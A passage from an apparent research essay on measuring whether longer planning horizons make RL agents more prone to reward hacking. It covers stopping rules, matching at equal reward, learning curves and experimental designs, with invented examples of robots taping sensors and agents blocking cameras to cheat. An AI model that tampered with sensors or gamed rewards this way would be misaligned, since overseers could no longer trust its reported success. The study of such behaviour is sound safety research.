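An agent that cheats in half its episodes and fails in the rest averages a reward of 1 in training, the same as an agent that always does the task properly. The ideal reward, which measures whether the agent behaved as intended, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. But it is also 0 for both a skilled cheat and an honest agent that can't push a box into the hole at all, so matching on ideal reward could pair those two.

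To measure skill, the experimenter has to take away the opportunity to cheat. In Camera Dropbox, this could mean moving the camera where no box can block it. In test-driven development, it could mean giving both twins the same thorough tests and scoring only their code. The measurement still isn't perfect, because a twin that has learned to return a constant may keep doing so even if it could write good code.

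### When cheating raises the reward

Suppose both cleaning robots stop at a task reward of 80, when the long twin tapes its sensor in 40 per cent of episodes and the short twin in 5 per cent. If taping adds 30 points to an episode, it supplies 12 of the long twin's 80 points and 1.5 of the short twin's. Cleaning supplies the other 68 and 78.5. The gap in skill is therefore

gap in skill = reward from taping × difference in taping rates = 30 × 0.35 = 10.5 points

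Stopping at equal task reward matches the twins' skill less well as the difference in their tampering grows. In the invented World B, this mismatch made the effect of patience look smaller than it was. Where skill reduces tampering, the effect looks larger than it is, because the long twin's lower skill adds to its tampering.

Even when tampering inflates reward, comparing twins at equal reward usually can't create a false difference in how often they tamper. If tampering depended only on skill, and more skill always meant more reward, twins with equal reward would have equal skill and would tamper equally often. The exception is a task where tampering falls so steeply with skill that an unskilled agent that tampers gets the same reward as a skilled one that doesn't.

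Correcting the reward by looking only at episodes without tampering can make a robot seem more skilled than it is. If the robot tapes its sensor mainly in very dirty rooms, the remaining episodes are the easy ones. A separate test in which neither robot can reach the sensor avoids this problem.

### When no match exists

In the loan task, an agent that doesn't use nationality can average a reward of at most 0.4. The long twin earned more than that, so no honest twin can match its reward, however long it trains. A statistical model fitted to both twins' results would still produce a prediction for an honest agent with a reward of 0.8, even though no such agent can exist.

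Matching below the limit causes a different problem, because the long twin passes the target on its way to higher rewards. Stopping both twins at 0.3, for example, would probably capture the long twin's early strategy of slanting the summaries and miss its later one, which relied on reading its own signals. The twins could also reach 0.3 in different ways, the short twin by judging applicants' finances and the long twin partly by using their nationality.

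Suppose an experimenter sets a target of 0.5 and drops every run that fails to reach it. That would remove all the honest short-horizon runs except any that reached the target by luck. The other remaining runs would be those that had somehow learned to use nationality, so the short horizon would look much less safe than it was. The results should therefore include the share of runs that reach the target. The twins can't be compared at equal reward above the highest reward that both reach.

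### Stopping at a lucky checkpoint

An honest loan agent can appear to beat its limit of 0.4 by chance. If its true accuracy is 70 per cent, it will get at least 75 decisions right in about 16 per cent of tests of 100 applications. Its measured reward in those tests will be at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If an experimenter tests it at ten checkpoints, with new applications each time, the chance of at least one such score is about 83 per cent. A rule that stops training at the first score of 0.5 or more would probably stop this run, although the agent's true reward was never above 0.4.

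The same thing happens while a twin is still improving towards a target it can reach, and it affects slow learners more. Suppose the target is 80 and each test adds an error of +4, 0 or −4 to the true reward, with equal probability. The fast twin's true reward is 72, 76, 80 and 84 at successive checkpoints, while the slow twin's rises by 1 each time.

At 76, the fast twin reaches the target only if the error is +4, which has a probability of 1/3. If it continues to 80, it stops there unless the error is −4, so the probability of stopping at 80 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The other 2/9 of runs stop at 84. The average true reward at the stopping point is

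76 × 1/3 + 80 × 4/9 + 84 × 2/9 = 79.6

The slow twin has four chances to stop too early, at 76, 77, 78 and 79. The same calculation gives:

| At the first score of 80 or more | Fast twin | Slow twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured reward | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Average true reward | 79.6 | 77.7 |

The measured rewards suggest a close match, but the slow twin is really about 2 points behind.

Luck can also distort the tampering rate. If a robot happens to tape its sensor in more of the test episodes than usual, its reward goes up and it is more likely to reach the target. An experimenter who then counts tampering in those same episodes will overestimate how often the robot does it.

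The remedy is to save the checkpoint and measure its reward, skill and tampering again on fresh episodes that were not used to choose it. In the example, fresh episodes would give average rewards of 79.6 and 77.7, showing that the twins' rewards are not equal. Testing one checkpoint after another until a fresh test also reaches 80 would bring the problem back, because it would again select for a lucky score. Using more episodes per test from the start also helps, because four times as many episodes halve the typical error.

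### Extra training for the slower twin

The slower twin needs more updates to reach the same reward. In the invented World C, those extra updates alone made the long twin tamper more.

Recent work on image generation illustrates how much the amount of training can differ at equal reward. Diffusion models produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. They can be fine-tuned with reinforcement learning that rewards the finished image. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) measured how long six training methods took to reach the same average reward of 0.388, using a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. The quickest took 2.46 hours on a graphics processor and the slowest 9.55. The paper's own method, iADD, took 7.43 hours, and DDPO, a standard method, took 2.55.

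These times depend on how long each update takes as well as on the number of updates. Much of iADD's extra time went on generating several versions of each image and scoring them along the way. Twins trained with the same algorithm would differ less in time per update, so a large difference in total time would more likely mean a large difference in the number of updates.

### What matching showed in image generation

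The following two experiments show how an equal-reward comparison works in practice, but they compared training methods rather than long and short horizons.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until its aesthetic score, a model's estimate of how attractive the images are, came close to 6.0. They then compared the results on 12 other measures. Their own method, SGPO, uses different rewards for the early, middle and late stages of removing noise. Some of the results were:

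| Method | Aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.514 | Not given | 30.31 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 49.36 | 29.81 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 63.31 | 28.18 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 53.32 | 26.21 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 101.4 | 25.95 |

FID measures how far the generated images are from a set of reference images. Yan and colleagues use the Inception Score to measure diversity. SGPO came first or second on all 12 measures and TDPO on none.

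Yan and colleagues also compared reward after equal numbers of queries, and SGPO's rose fastest. That comparison can't show whether a method damages its images less for a given gain in reward, because the method with worse images may simply have reached a higher reward. When rewards were nearly equal, the differences in quality and diversity were still large, and this explanation is much weaker there.

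However, the rewards were only loosely matched. The aesthetic score rose by 0.445 with DPOK and by 0.558 with TDPO, about 25 per cent more, so some of TDPO's extra damage could come from its extra reward. Differences in reward can't explain the whole pattern, because DPOK had a slightly lower reward than SGPO and still did worse on FID and Inception Score. But the equal-reward comparison can't rule out that SGPO, which learned faster, changed its images less because it needed fewer updates.

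Comparing methods at one reward is also weak evidence of how they compare at higher rewards. Yan and colleagues looked at a range of aesthetic scores and found that SGPO performed well at scores below 7 but deteriorated somewhat later in training. They would not have seen this if they had stopped every method near 6.0.

Neupane and colleagues had a similar reason for matching. When they compared iADD with another recent method, DanceGRPO, at matched checkpoints, DanceGRPO had a slightly higher reward (0.389 against 0.383) and a lower Inception Score (1.275 against 1.304). From these numbers alone, the loss of diversity could be a result of the extra reward.

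Another comparison was meant to measure diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. All the fine-tuned methods in it were penalized for moving away from the starting model. iADD did best on both measures, with a diversity of 1.300 and a reward of 0.380, compared with 1.286 and 0.358 for DPOK.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the description. If iADD had a diversity of 1.300 at a reward of 0.38, it should not have had a diversity of only 1.285 at the same reward, unless the measurements were noisy or its diversity changed while its reward did not. The numbers would make more sense if each row described a single checkpoint, but then the methods were not all matched on reward. This uncertainty makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears.

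In a third comparison, Neupane and colleagues used generated 3D bedrooms, with a reward for placing a television stand in front of the bed. Before training, 54 per cent of objects overlapped with others. When the methods reached the same average reward, the share was 59 per cent for iADD and 63 to 64 per cent for the two alternatives. All three methods therefore increased the overlap, and iADD increased it the least.

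None of these rewards measures skill cleanly. Neupane and colleagues note that for "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken near a chessboard. This matters less for their purpose, which was to find out how much quality and diversity a method loses for a given reward. It matters more for twins, because a claim about patience needs twins that are equally good at the task itself.

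### Earlier attempts to match learners

Researchers in other fields who tried to compare learners at equal performance ran into several of the same problems.

#### Networks with equal training loss

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) examined which properties of a neural network predict its generalisation gap, the difference between its error on new images and on training images. The main analysis used every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Each network trained until its training loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the training labels, reached 0.01.

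They rejected equal epochs because some networks learn faster and would fit the training images more closely by the end of training. The training loss alone could then predict much of the generalisation gap, and a property might look informative only because it reflected the loss. They also preferred loss to the error rate, which is noisier and can't distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

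The rule created the same overlap problem and so limited what they could study. They discarded networks that never reached 0.01. They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) because many networks trained that way could not reach the target.

The match was also imperfect because Jiang and colleagues estimated the loss from 100 random batches, as constantly calculating it on every training image would have taken too much computation. The true losses were centred on 0.01 but varied. These small differences had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the generalisation gap, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The later study *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) kept the target of 0.01 but calculated the loss over the entire training set.

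Even if the networks had been matched more exactly, their training histories would still have differed. The number of steps a network took to reach a loss of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with its generalisation gap, so slower networks tended to generalise better. Among networks that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the correlation was −0.86. A setting can evidently both slow learning and change the final result, and the same problem arises when comparing training horizons.

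#### Fast and slow learners

The psychologist Benton Underwood found a similar problem in research on forgetting. To test whether slow learners also forget faster, experimenters could have everyone practise a list until they reached the same score, then measure how much they remember later. In *Speed of Learning and Amount Retained* (1954), Underwood argued that fast learners finish this practice with stronger memories, because the final trial teaches people as well as measuring what they know, and fast learners gain more from it.

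Suppose two people each recall 8 words on the final trial. If tested again immediately, the fast learner would recall 10 and the slow learner 9. If they recall 8 and 7 the next day, the slow learner seems to have forgotten more when compared with the final trial, but each has lost 2 words since the end of training.

Underwood corrected for this by using people's earlier answers to estimate what they would have recalled on one more immediate trial, and measuring forgetting from that estimate. He developed the method further in *Degree of Learning and the Measurement of Forgetting* (1964). With this kind of correction, fast and slow learners forgot at much the same rate.

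Twins can have the same problem if the training code records the reward from a batch of episodes, updates the model on that batch, and then saves the updated model. The saved model differs slightly from the one that earned the reward, and the difference is larger for the twin that learns more from each update. Testing the saved checkpoint on fresh episodes solves this too.

#### Children with the same reading level

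In dyslexia research, comparing dyslexic children with other children of the same age leaves cause and effect unclear. If the dyslexic children are worse at noticing the sounds in words, this weakness might have caused their reading difficulties, or it might have come from reading less and so getting less practice with sounds. A reading-level match compares dyslexic children with younger children who read equally well.

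Bradley and Bryant used this design in *Difficulties in Auditory Organisation as a Possible Cause of Reading Backwardness* (1978). They compared poor readers aged about ten with typical readers just under seven who read at the same level. The older children were worse at picking out the word that sounded different from the others, and reading level could not explain the difference.

Bryant and Goswami described the limits of matching children by reading level in *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Reading Level Design* (1986). If the older dyslexic children do worse than the younger children, the result is informative. If the groups do equally well, the older children may still have a weakness that their extra years of experience conceal. With a same-age match, a difference is ambiguous, but if dyslexic children do as well as better readers of their own age, the ability tested is unlikely to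 explain their difficulties. Bryant and Goswami therefore recommended using both matches, along with studies that train the suspected skill to see whether reading improves.

Stopping both twins at equal steps is like matching children by age, and stopping them at equal reward is like matching them by reading level, with the slower twin in the place of the older child. The older children's extra experience should help them with sounds, so it can't explain why they do worse. But extra updates may well make a twin tamper more, so a higher tampering rate in a slower long twin is harder to interpret.

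## What does comparing whole learning curves add?

Comparing the short- and long-horizon agents at every checkpoint can show whether tampering rises with skill, rises with the number of updates, or differs between the agents even when skill and updates are equal. A comparison at a single stopping point can't show this. But even whole curves can't rule out that some unmeasured kind of progress explains a difference between the agents, and the extra data gives experimenters more ways to select a misleading result.

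### Two plots of the same checkpoints

At each checkpoint, the experimenter measures how often the twin shows the target behaviour. They also measure its skill with a test in which the target behaviour is impossible. They then plot the rate of the target behaviour against training steps and, separately, against skill.

In the invented World A, where behaviour depends only on skill, the twins' curves separate when plotted against steps but coincide when plotted against skill. The reverse is true in World C, where behaviour depends on the number of updates. In World B, where the long twin has learned a delayed-payoff strategy, the curves separate on both plots. The table gives the long twin's rate, then the short twin's, at four points.

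| World | After 200 steps | After 800 steps | At skill 0.5 | At skill 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 and 0.15 | 0.96 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| B | 0.63 and 0 | 0.98 and 0 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 |
| C | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.14 and 0.07 | 0.28 and 0.14 |

A gap on both plots suggests patience only if the long twin has the higher rate on each, as with the two stopping rules. Suppose the rate is skill × steps/1000, and each twin learns as fast as it did in World A. After 400 steps, the long twin's rate is 0.35 and the short twin's is 0.25. At a skill of 0.75, the long twin's rate is 0.21 and the short twin's is 0.42, because the short twin took twice as many steps to reach that skill.

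Whole curves also help when one twin learns faster at first and the other overtakes it, which can make both equal-steps and equal-reward comparisons misleading. Where their skill curves cross, the twins have equal skill and have had the same number of updates. If the target behaviour depended only on those two things, its rate would be the same for both twins at that step, so any gap must have another cause. Noise makes the exact crossing hard to locate, so experimenters would need several runs and should look at the checkpoints on either side.

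The other cause could still be something besides patience. The long twin might have spent more of its training moving furniture, and so become better at handling objects, including wrapping a sensor in tape. A cleaning test wouldn't measure that skill. The long twin would tamper more at equal steps and at equal cleaning skill, but a short twin with the same practice might tamper just as often. The experimenter could test how well each twin handles tape and use that score as another axis, but they could always have missed some other relevant ability.

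Farquhar and colleagues plotted curves over training for both their language-model tasks, with a thin line for each random seed and a thick line for the average. Such curves can show changes in strategy, like the one in the loan task.

### A precedent in developmental psychology

Like dyslexia researchers, psychologists who study children with intellectual disabilities have often compared them with two groups, one matched by age and the other by mental age, meaning the raw score on an intelligence test. *Verbal Working Memory Processes in Students With Mild and Borderline Intellectual Disabilities* explains that researchers infer a delay if the children with disabilities do worse than the same-age group but as well as the mental-age group. If they do worse than both, researchers infer that the ability has developed differently. A delay resembles World A, where the difference disappears at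 equal skill.

Thomas and colleagues (2009) proposed comparing developmental trajectories instead of matched groups. The researcher plots each child's score against age or mental age, fits a line for each group, and compares where the lines start and how steeply they rise. *Dissociation of Cross-Sectional Trajectories for Verbal and Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Development*, which applies the method to a rare genetic syndrome, notes that a group average can hide a peak in performance followed by a decline. According to *The Perfect Match!*, a review of ways to match children in such research, trajectories also let researchers include children with a wider range of abilities, though few use them.

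The method needs a measure of ability that is related to the task. In *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability*, mental age correlated with scores on two spatial tasks but not with scores on finding a route in virtual reality, so the researchers compared group averages for route finding. It makes sense to check for this correlation in twins too, but finding it doesn't prove that skill is the right axis. In World C, skill and the target behaviour rise together in both twins, although neither affects the other.

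### Distance from the starting model

Another possible axis is distance from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used it to study language models that trained against an imperfect reward model, which is a model that scores answers. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for what people really want. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for reinforcement learning as

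gold score = d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold score is 1 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4, and falls back to 0 at about 55.

The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the KL divergence as a budget and examines how large that budget should be, given the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

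Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to make it fall, so the two methods differed at equal divergence. But the relationship between the imperfect reward model's score and the gold score was similar for both. Much of the difference therefore depended on the choice of axis, as it does in World A.

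Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is, how hard the policy is to supervise or how surprising it is. They were criticising attempts to prevent reward hacking by keeping a model close to its starting point, but the objection also applies to using distance as an axis. Suppose a language model controls the cleaning robot and writes 5,000 tokens in each episode. A slight change of style that adds 0.001 to the divergence per token adds 5 over the episode. If the robot has one chance per episode to tape its sensor, raising the rate of taping from 5 to 40 per cent adds only about 0.56. Two robots could therefore be equally far from the starting model for reasons that have little to do with tampering.

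Distance from the starting model is still a useful check. If the short twin has barely moved, its low rate of tampering may just be the starting model's rate.

### Area under the curve

The simplest way to summarise a curve is to take the area under it and divide by the length of training, which gives the average over the run. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, used such areas to test a method in which a long-horizon agent borrows features from networks with shorter horizons. In their early experiments on Atari games, they paired runs that had the same random seed and calculated

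normalised difference = 2 × (area X − area Y) / (|area X| + |area Y|)

The result lies between −2 and 2. It is 1 if the long twin tampers in 30 per cent of episodes on average and the short twin in 10 per cent, but it is also 1 if the rates are 0.3 and 0.1 per cent. If the short twin never tampers, the result is 2 however rarely the long twin does. Experimenters who use this formula should therefore also report the areas.

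An average over the whole run can also hide a reversal. Che and colleagues tested their method on 720 matched pairs of runs in which an agent controlled a simulated dog or humanoid. These were the differences in return between their method and the standard one:

| Part of training | Average difference in return |
|---|---|
| First half | −12.71 |
| Second half | +27.03 |
| Whole run | +7.16 |
| End of training | +39.09 |

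The method was behind at first and well ahead later, but someone who saw only the whole-run figure could think it had a small advantage throughout. With one of the two training algorithms, the whole-run difference was −2.97, although the agents that used the method finished 30.76 ahead.

The area under a learning curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Over 800 steps in World A, the average rate is 0.63 for the long twin and 0.38 for the short twin, because the long twin learns faster. If the curves are plotted against skill instead of steps, the areas are equal over the range that both twins reach.

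### Time to a threshold

A learning curve can also be summarised by the number of steps a twin needs to reach a chosen level, like the 1 per cent failure rate in the digit-labelling experiment. The experimenter could record when the rate of the target behaviour first reaches 25 per cent, and the twin's skill at that step. In World A, the long twin takes 139 steps and the short twin takes 277. Both have a skill of 0.5 when they reach that rate, so the number of steps differs only because the twins learn at different speeds.

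In World B, the short twin never reaches the threshold, so its run shows only that the behaviour did not reach 25 per cent before training ended. An average starting time can't include such runs, so the results should also include the share of runs that reach the threshold, as with the equal-reward rule.

The choice of threshold can also change which twin looks worse. A twin that quickly reaches a tampering rate of 5 per cent and stays there would look worse than the other twin at a threshold of 5 per cent but better at 25 per cent.

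### Fitted curves

A fitted curve can separate how fast a model learns from how well it eventually performs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models that learned to solve maths problems, in a project that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). Every 100 training steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted this curve:

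R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one comparison, they raised the limit on the length of the model's output from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000:

| Output limit | C_mid in GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A |
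|---|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| About 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

By these fits, the model with the shorter limit has made 79 per cent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the model with the longer limit only 18 per cent. Anyone who stopped both there would prefer the shorter limit, although the longer one eventually performs better. The gap of 0.035 between their ceilings is larger than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues treat as the threshold for a meaningful difference, which they based on three repeated runs of the basic recipe whose ceilings were within 0.015 of each other.

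The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted their own curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and got a ceiling of 0.645, close to the level of about 0.65 where the run levelled off. A power law, another common choice, gave an impossible ceiling of 1.0 on the same data. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while their own curve still gave 0.645.

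*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious about ceilings. It argues that performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond most projects' budgets. It also examines an alternative curve with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount of reward. Both curves fitted the data very well. Their predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in maths, but less so in coding and planning. If the two curves fit equally well, the data can't show whether performance has a ceiling.

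An experimenter could fit curves to the twins' target behaviour itself. If the ceilings were equal and only C_mid differed, the short twin would only be slower to develop the behaviour. But if the short twin never tampers during the experiment, the data would fit both a ceiling of 0 and a C_mid far beyond the end of training. A curve that only rises also can't describe a form of cheating that appears and is then replaced by another.

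A curve fitted early in training may not hold later, and the size of the change can depend on the horizon. In the digit-labelling experiment, Hilton and colleagues fitted separate curves to early, middle and late training. The constant that describes how fast performance improves with experience was lower in the early and middle periods than in the late one, especially at short horizons. Fits to early checkpoints could therefore underestimate the later progress of a short-horizon agent more than that of its long-horizon twin.

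### Measuring skill in units of compute

Equal gains in reward don't always mean equal progress. In StarPilot, a video game that Hilton and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of a level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20.

They therefore replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to that score. If averaging 10 points takes at least a million units of compute, every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of a million, however it trained. This keeps the scores in the same order but changes the distances between them, so it matters most for summaries that depend on those distances, such as the area under a curve.

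Both twins need the same scale, taken from one common family of models. If each twin had its own scale, its progress would by definition equal the compute it had used, at least at the most efficient model size. The scale would no longer show the difference in learning speed, and the plot against skill would turn back into a plot against compute. In World A, a skill of 0.75 would count as 277 steps for the long twin and 555 for the short twin, so the twins would seem to behave differently at equal skill. If the short twin's learning curve sets the scale for both, a skill of 0.75 counts as 555 steps for each, and their curves coincide again.

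### How much evidence a curve contains

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent. A robot that discovers the tape at step 300 will probably still be using it at step 400. If an experimenter trains five runs per twin and saves 100 checkpoints from each, they have five independent observations per twin. Treating all 500 checkpoints as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

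One solution is to resample whole runs. The experimenter draws runs at random, allowing repeats, keeps each run's complete curve, and recalculates the gap between the twins, repeating the process thousands of times. Che and colleagues had results for 57 Atari games, so they resampled whole games 10,000 times, keeping each game's four seeds together. With twins trained on a single task, the experimenter can resample only runs, so the margin of error doesn't cover variation between tasks.

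With only five pairs of runs, there is a one in 16 chance that the same horizon will have the larger area under the learning curve in every pair, even if the horizon has no effect. With ten pairs, the chance falls to one in 512.

Margins of error also have to allow for the number of checkpoints. If the experimenter draws a separate 95 per cent interval at each of 20 independent checkpoints, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a gap where none exists. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5 per cent. To make a band for the entire curve, the experimenter can record the largest deviation along the curve in each resample, then make the band wide enough to contain 95 per cent of those largest deviations.

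Averaging runs before plotting the target behaviour against skill can create a false gap between the twins. In World A, the rate of the target behaviour is the square of skill. Suppose one twin has two runs with skills of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other has two runs that each have a skill of 0.5. Both twins have an average skill of 0.5, but the first has an average rate of 0.34 and the second 0.25. Plotting each run's curve separately and then averaging the rates at a given skill avoids this, as long as every run reaches that skill.

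Curves also let experimenters choose which stretch of training to emphasise. With the simulated dogs and humanoids, someone could have used the first half of training to argue against the new method and the second half to argue for it. Experimenters should therefore choose the stretch, the skill test and the summary before they see the results. If they have to choose afterwards, they can check whether the choice changes the conclusion. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, a cutoff they chose by trial. When they refitted their longest run with other starting and ending points, the fitted ceiling stayed between 0.645 and 0.655.

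## Can the experiment be designed so that the stopping rule matters less?

Yes, to some extent it can. Experimenters can calculate the best behaviour at each horizon instead of training agents, vary the delay before cheating is rewarded, or change an agent's horizon partway through training. The effect of patience should then appear as a pattern that depends much less on when training stops. Farquhar and colleagues tried three designs of this kind on Camera Dropbox, where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. Most of the other designs below are proposals that nobody appears to have tried on twins.

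### Calculating the best behaviour at each horizon

An agent that learns from experience may have had too little training. To avoid this problem, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which works out the best action in every situation from the rules of the task. It starts by giving every situation a value of 0, then repeatedly updates all the values:

new value = the highest, over all actions, of (reward for the action + old value of the situation it leads to)

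Each update extends the values one move ahead, so after M updates they cover M moves. The agent takes the action with the highest value after the last update, so at every move it plans M moves ahead. Farquhar and colleagues varied M from 1 to the full episode of 50 moves.

In an invented example, an honest agent can deliver a box in 4 moves. An agent that first blocks the camera delivers one box on move 9 and another on move 14. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01.

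- With M at 3 or less, the agent sees only the cost of moving and has no reason to push a box towards the hole.
- With M between 4 and 13, honest delivery is best. It earns 0.96, and blocking the camera would bring in at most one box within the agent's horizon.
- With M at 14 or more, cheating is best, because it earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same order. As M rose, the agents went from failing the task to doing it as intended, and then to cheating. The change was gradual, probably because the agents started from different positions and so had different distances to cover.

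Undertraining, noisy updates and poor exploration can't explain this pattern. M sets both the horizon and the number of updates, but five updates are enough to find the best five-move plan. A sixth update lengthens the agent's horizon without improving that plan. To separate the two completely, experimenters could set the horizon with gamma and repeat the updates until the values stop changing.

The middle range of M is the most informative. Agents there reliably deliver a box and still don't cheat, so incompetence doesn't explain their good behaviour, whereas at the shortest horizons it may.

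Approval complicates the comparison, because a longer horizon also means relying less on approval. In the formula Farquhar and colleagues give for intermediate horizons, the agent adds up M moves of real reward and then an approval score for where it ends up. They also ran a version with no approval, in which only the horizon changed. Those agents cheated less than agents whose approval included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, on scores of at most about 1, so bad approval can evidently lead to cheating too.

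Exact planning also needs a small task with fully known rules, so it can't be used with language models. It finds the behaviour that earns the most reward at each horizon, but a neural network might never learn that behaviour.

### Making the cheating take longer

If patience causes the cheating, agents should need a longer horizon to adopt a scheme that takes longer to pay off. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones. The agent had to block the camera with one, two or three of them, depending on the version. Requiring more boxes added moves to the cheating scheme but left the intended task unchanged. The more boxes the scheme required, the longer the planning horizon could be before agents cheated.

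They also enlarged the grid, which lengthens both the honest route and the cheating route. Both behaviours then needed a longer horizon. Changing the number of boxes is the better test because it delays only the cheating.

The invented case can be extended to show what patience predicts for trained twins. Suppose each extra box needed to block the camera adds 5 moves before the first delivery. Honest delivery still takes 4 moves. Ignoring the small cost of moving, cheating with one blocking box is worth more than honest delivery if

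gamma⁸ + gamma¹³ > gamma³

which is true when gamma is above about 0.91.

| Boxes needed to block the camera | Moves on which the two boxes go in | Cheating pays if gamma is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 14 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 14 and 19 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 19 and 24 | 0.96 |

General optimisation strength doesn't obviously predict these thresholds, because being a stronger optimiser doesn't tie cheating to a particular delay. But placing three boxes is also harder to discover and carry out than placing one. If the long twin is simply better trained, it may manage the three-box scheme while the short twin manages only the one-box scheme, and the results would look like patience. This objection applies to neural networks but not to an exact planner, which doesn't have to discover anything. Farquhar and colleagues ran the box-number test only with value iteration, an exact planner. Heath tried horizons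 of one and four moves and lists a systematic sweep over longer horizons as future work.

A stricter version, which nobody appears to have tried, would train one agent for much longer at a gamma where cheating is worth less than honest delivery. At 0.93, for example, the two-box scheme is worth 0.66 and honest delivery 0.80. Extra training should keep the cheating rare or reduce it if patience is the explanation, but increase it if the cause is optimisation strength.

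Another way to close the gap is to lengthen the delay without making the scheme harder. Tasks like this already exist in research on delayed reward. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small tests, includes an "umbrella" problem that varies in length from 1 to 100 steps. The first action alone determines the final reward, and the rewards along the way are random and don't depend on what the agent does (*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, 2023). In the Discounting Chain, one choice leads to a final reward of either 1 or slightly more after a variable number of steps (*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

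For the cleaning robot, this could mean a piece of tape that takes one step to apply but only starts to fool the sensor 5, 10 or 20 steps later. Applying the tape would take the same skill whatever the delay. Longer delays would still make learning noisier, so if the long twin doesn't tamper when the delay is 20 steps, it may have needed more training.

Experimenters should also not expect the rate below the threshold to be exactly zero. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs a task with a series of forks, in which a planner that looks k steps ahead earns nothing because every reward arrives on step k + 1 and a misleading hint favours the wrong branch. Without the hint, a planner that guessed would be right about half the time. Farquhar and colleagues also note that an agent can set up a long scheme by accident if the set-up happens to earn a high reward within its horizon.

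### Starting from an agent that already cheats

An agent trained with a short horizon might behave well only because it never finds out how to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues ruled this out in Camera Dropbox by starting from a neural network that always cheated and training it with a one-step horizon and approval. The network stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

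A one-step horizon could undo the habit because approval is the reward that an honest agent would go on to collect from the next situation. If the honest delivery is four moves away, a move towards it leaves three moves and scores 0.97, while a move in the wrong direction leaves five and scores 0.95. The honest move therefore earns 0.02 more immediately, and the one-step horizon excludes the later reward for blocking the camera.

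Farquhar and colleagues plotted only the best of three trials, chosen by observed reward, though they say the other two were similar. This choice would have excluded a run that failed at the task. It probably didn't favour their conclusion about cheating, since a run that kept cheating would have earned more reward from the environment.

A more serious limitation is that the approval was exact, so the test can't show how much of the change came from the approval and how much from the short horizon. Two more runs starting from the same cheating agent would help, one with a long horizon and one with a short horizon but no approval.

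Oddly, an agent that could already push boxes learned no faster than a new one. Its skill may not have carried over to the honest route, or it may have spent the time it saved breaking the old habit. Twins that start from the same skilled model may not stay equally skilled for long.

A shared start could still be useful for a full pair of twins. Suppose both begin as the same robot, which cleans well and tapes its sensor in 20 per cent of episodes, so they start with equal skill and equal training. If tampering then rises in the long twin and falls in the short twin, a difference in learning speed probably isn't the cause, because two agents on the same path at different speeds would usually move in the same direction. They could move in opposite directions if tampering rises and then falls during training, since the faster twin could already be past the peak.

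### Scoring the same episodes at two horizons

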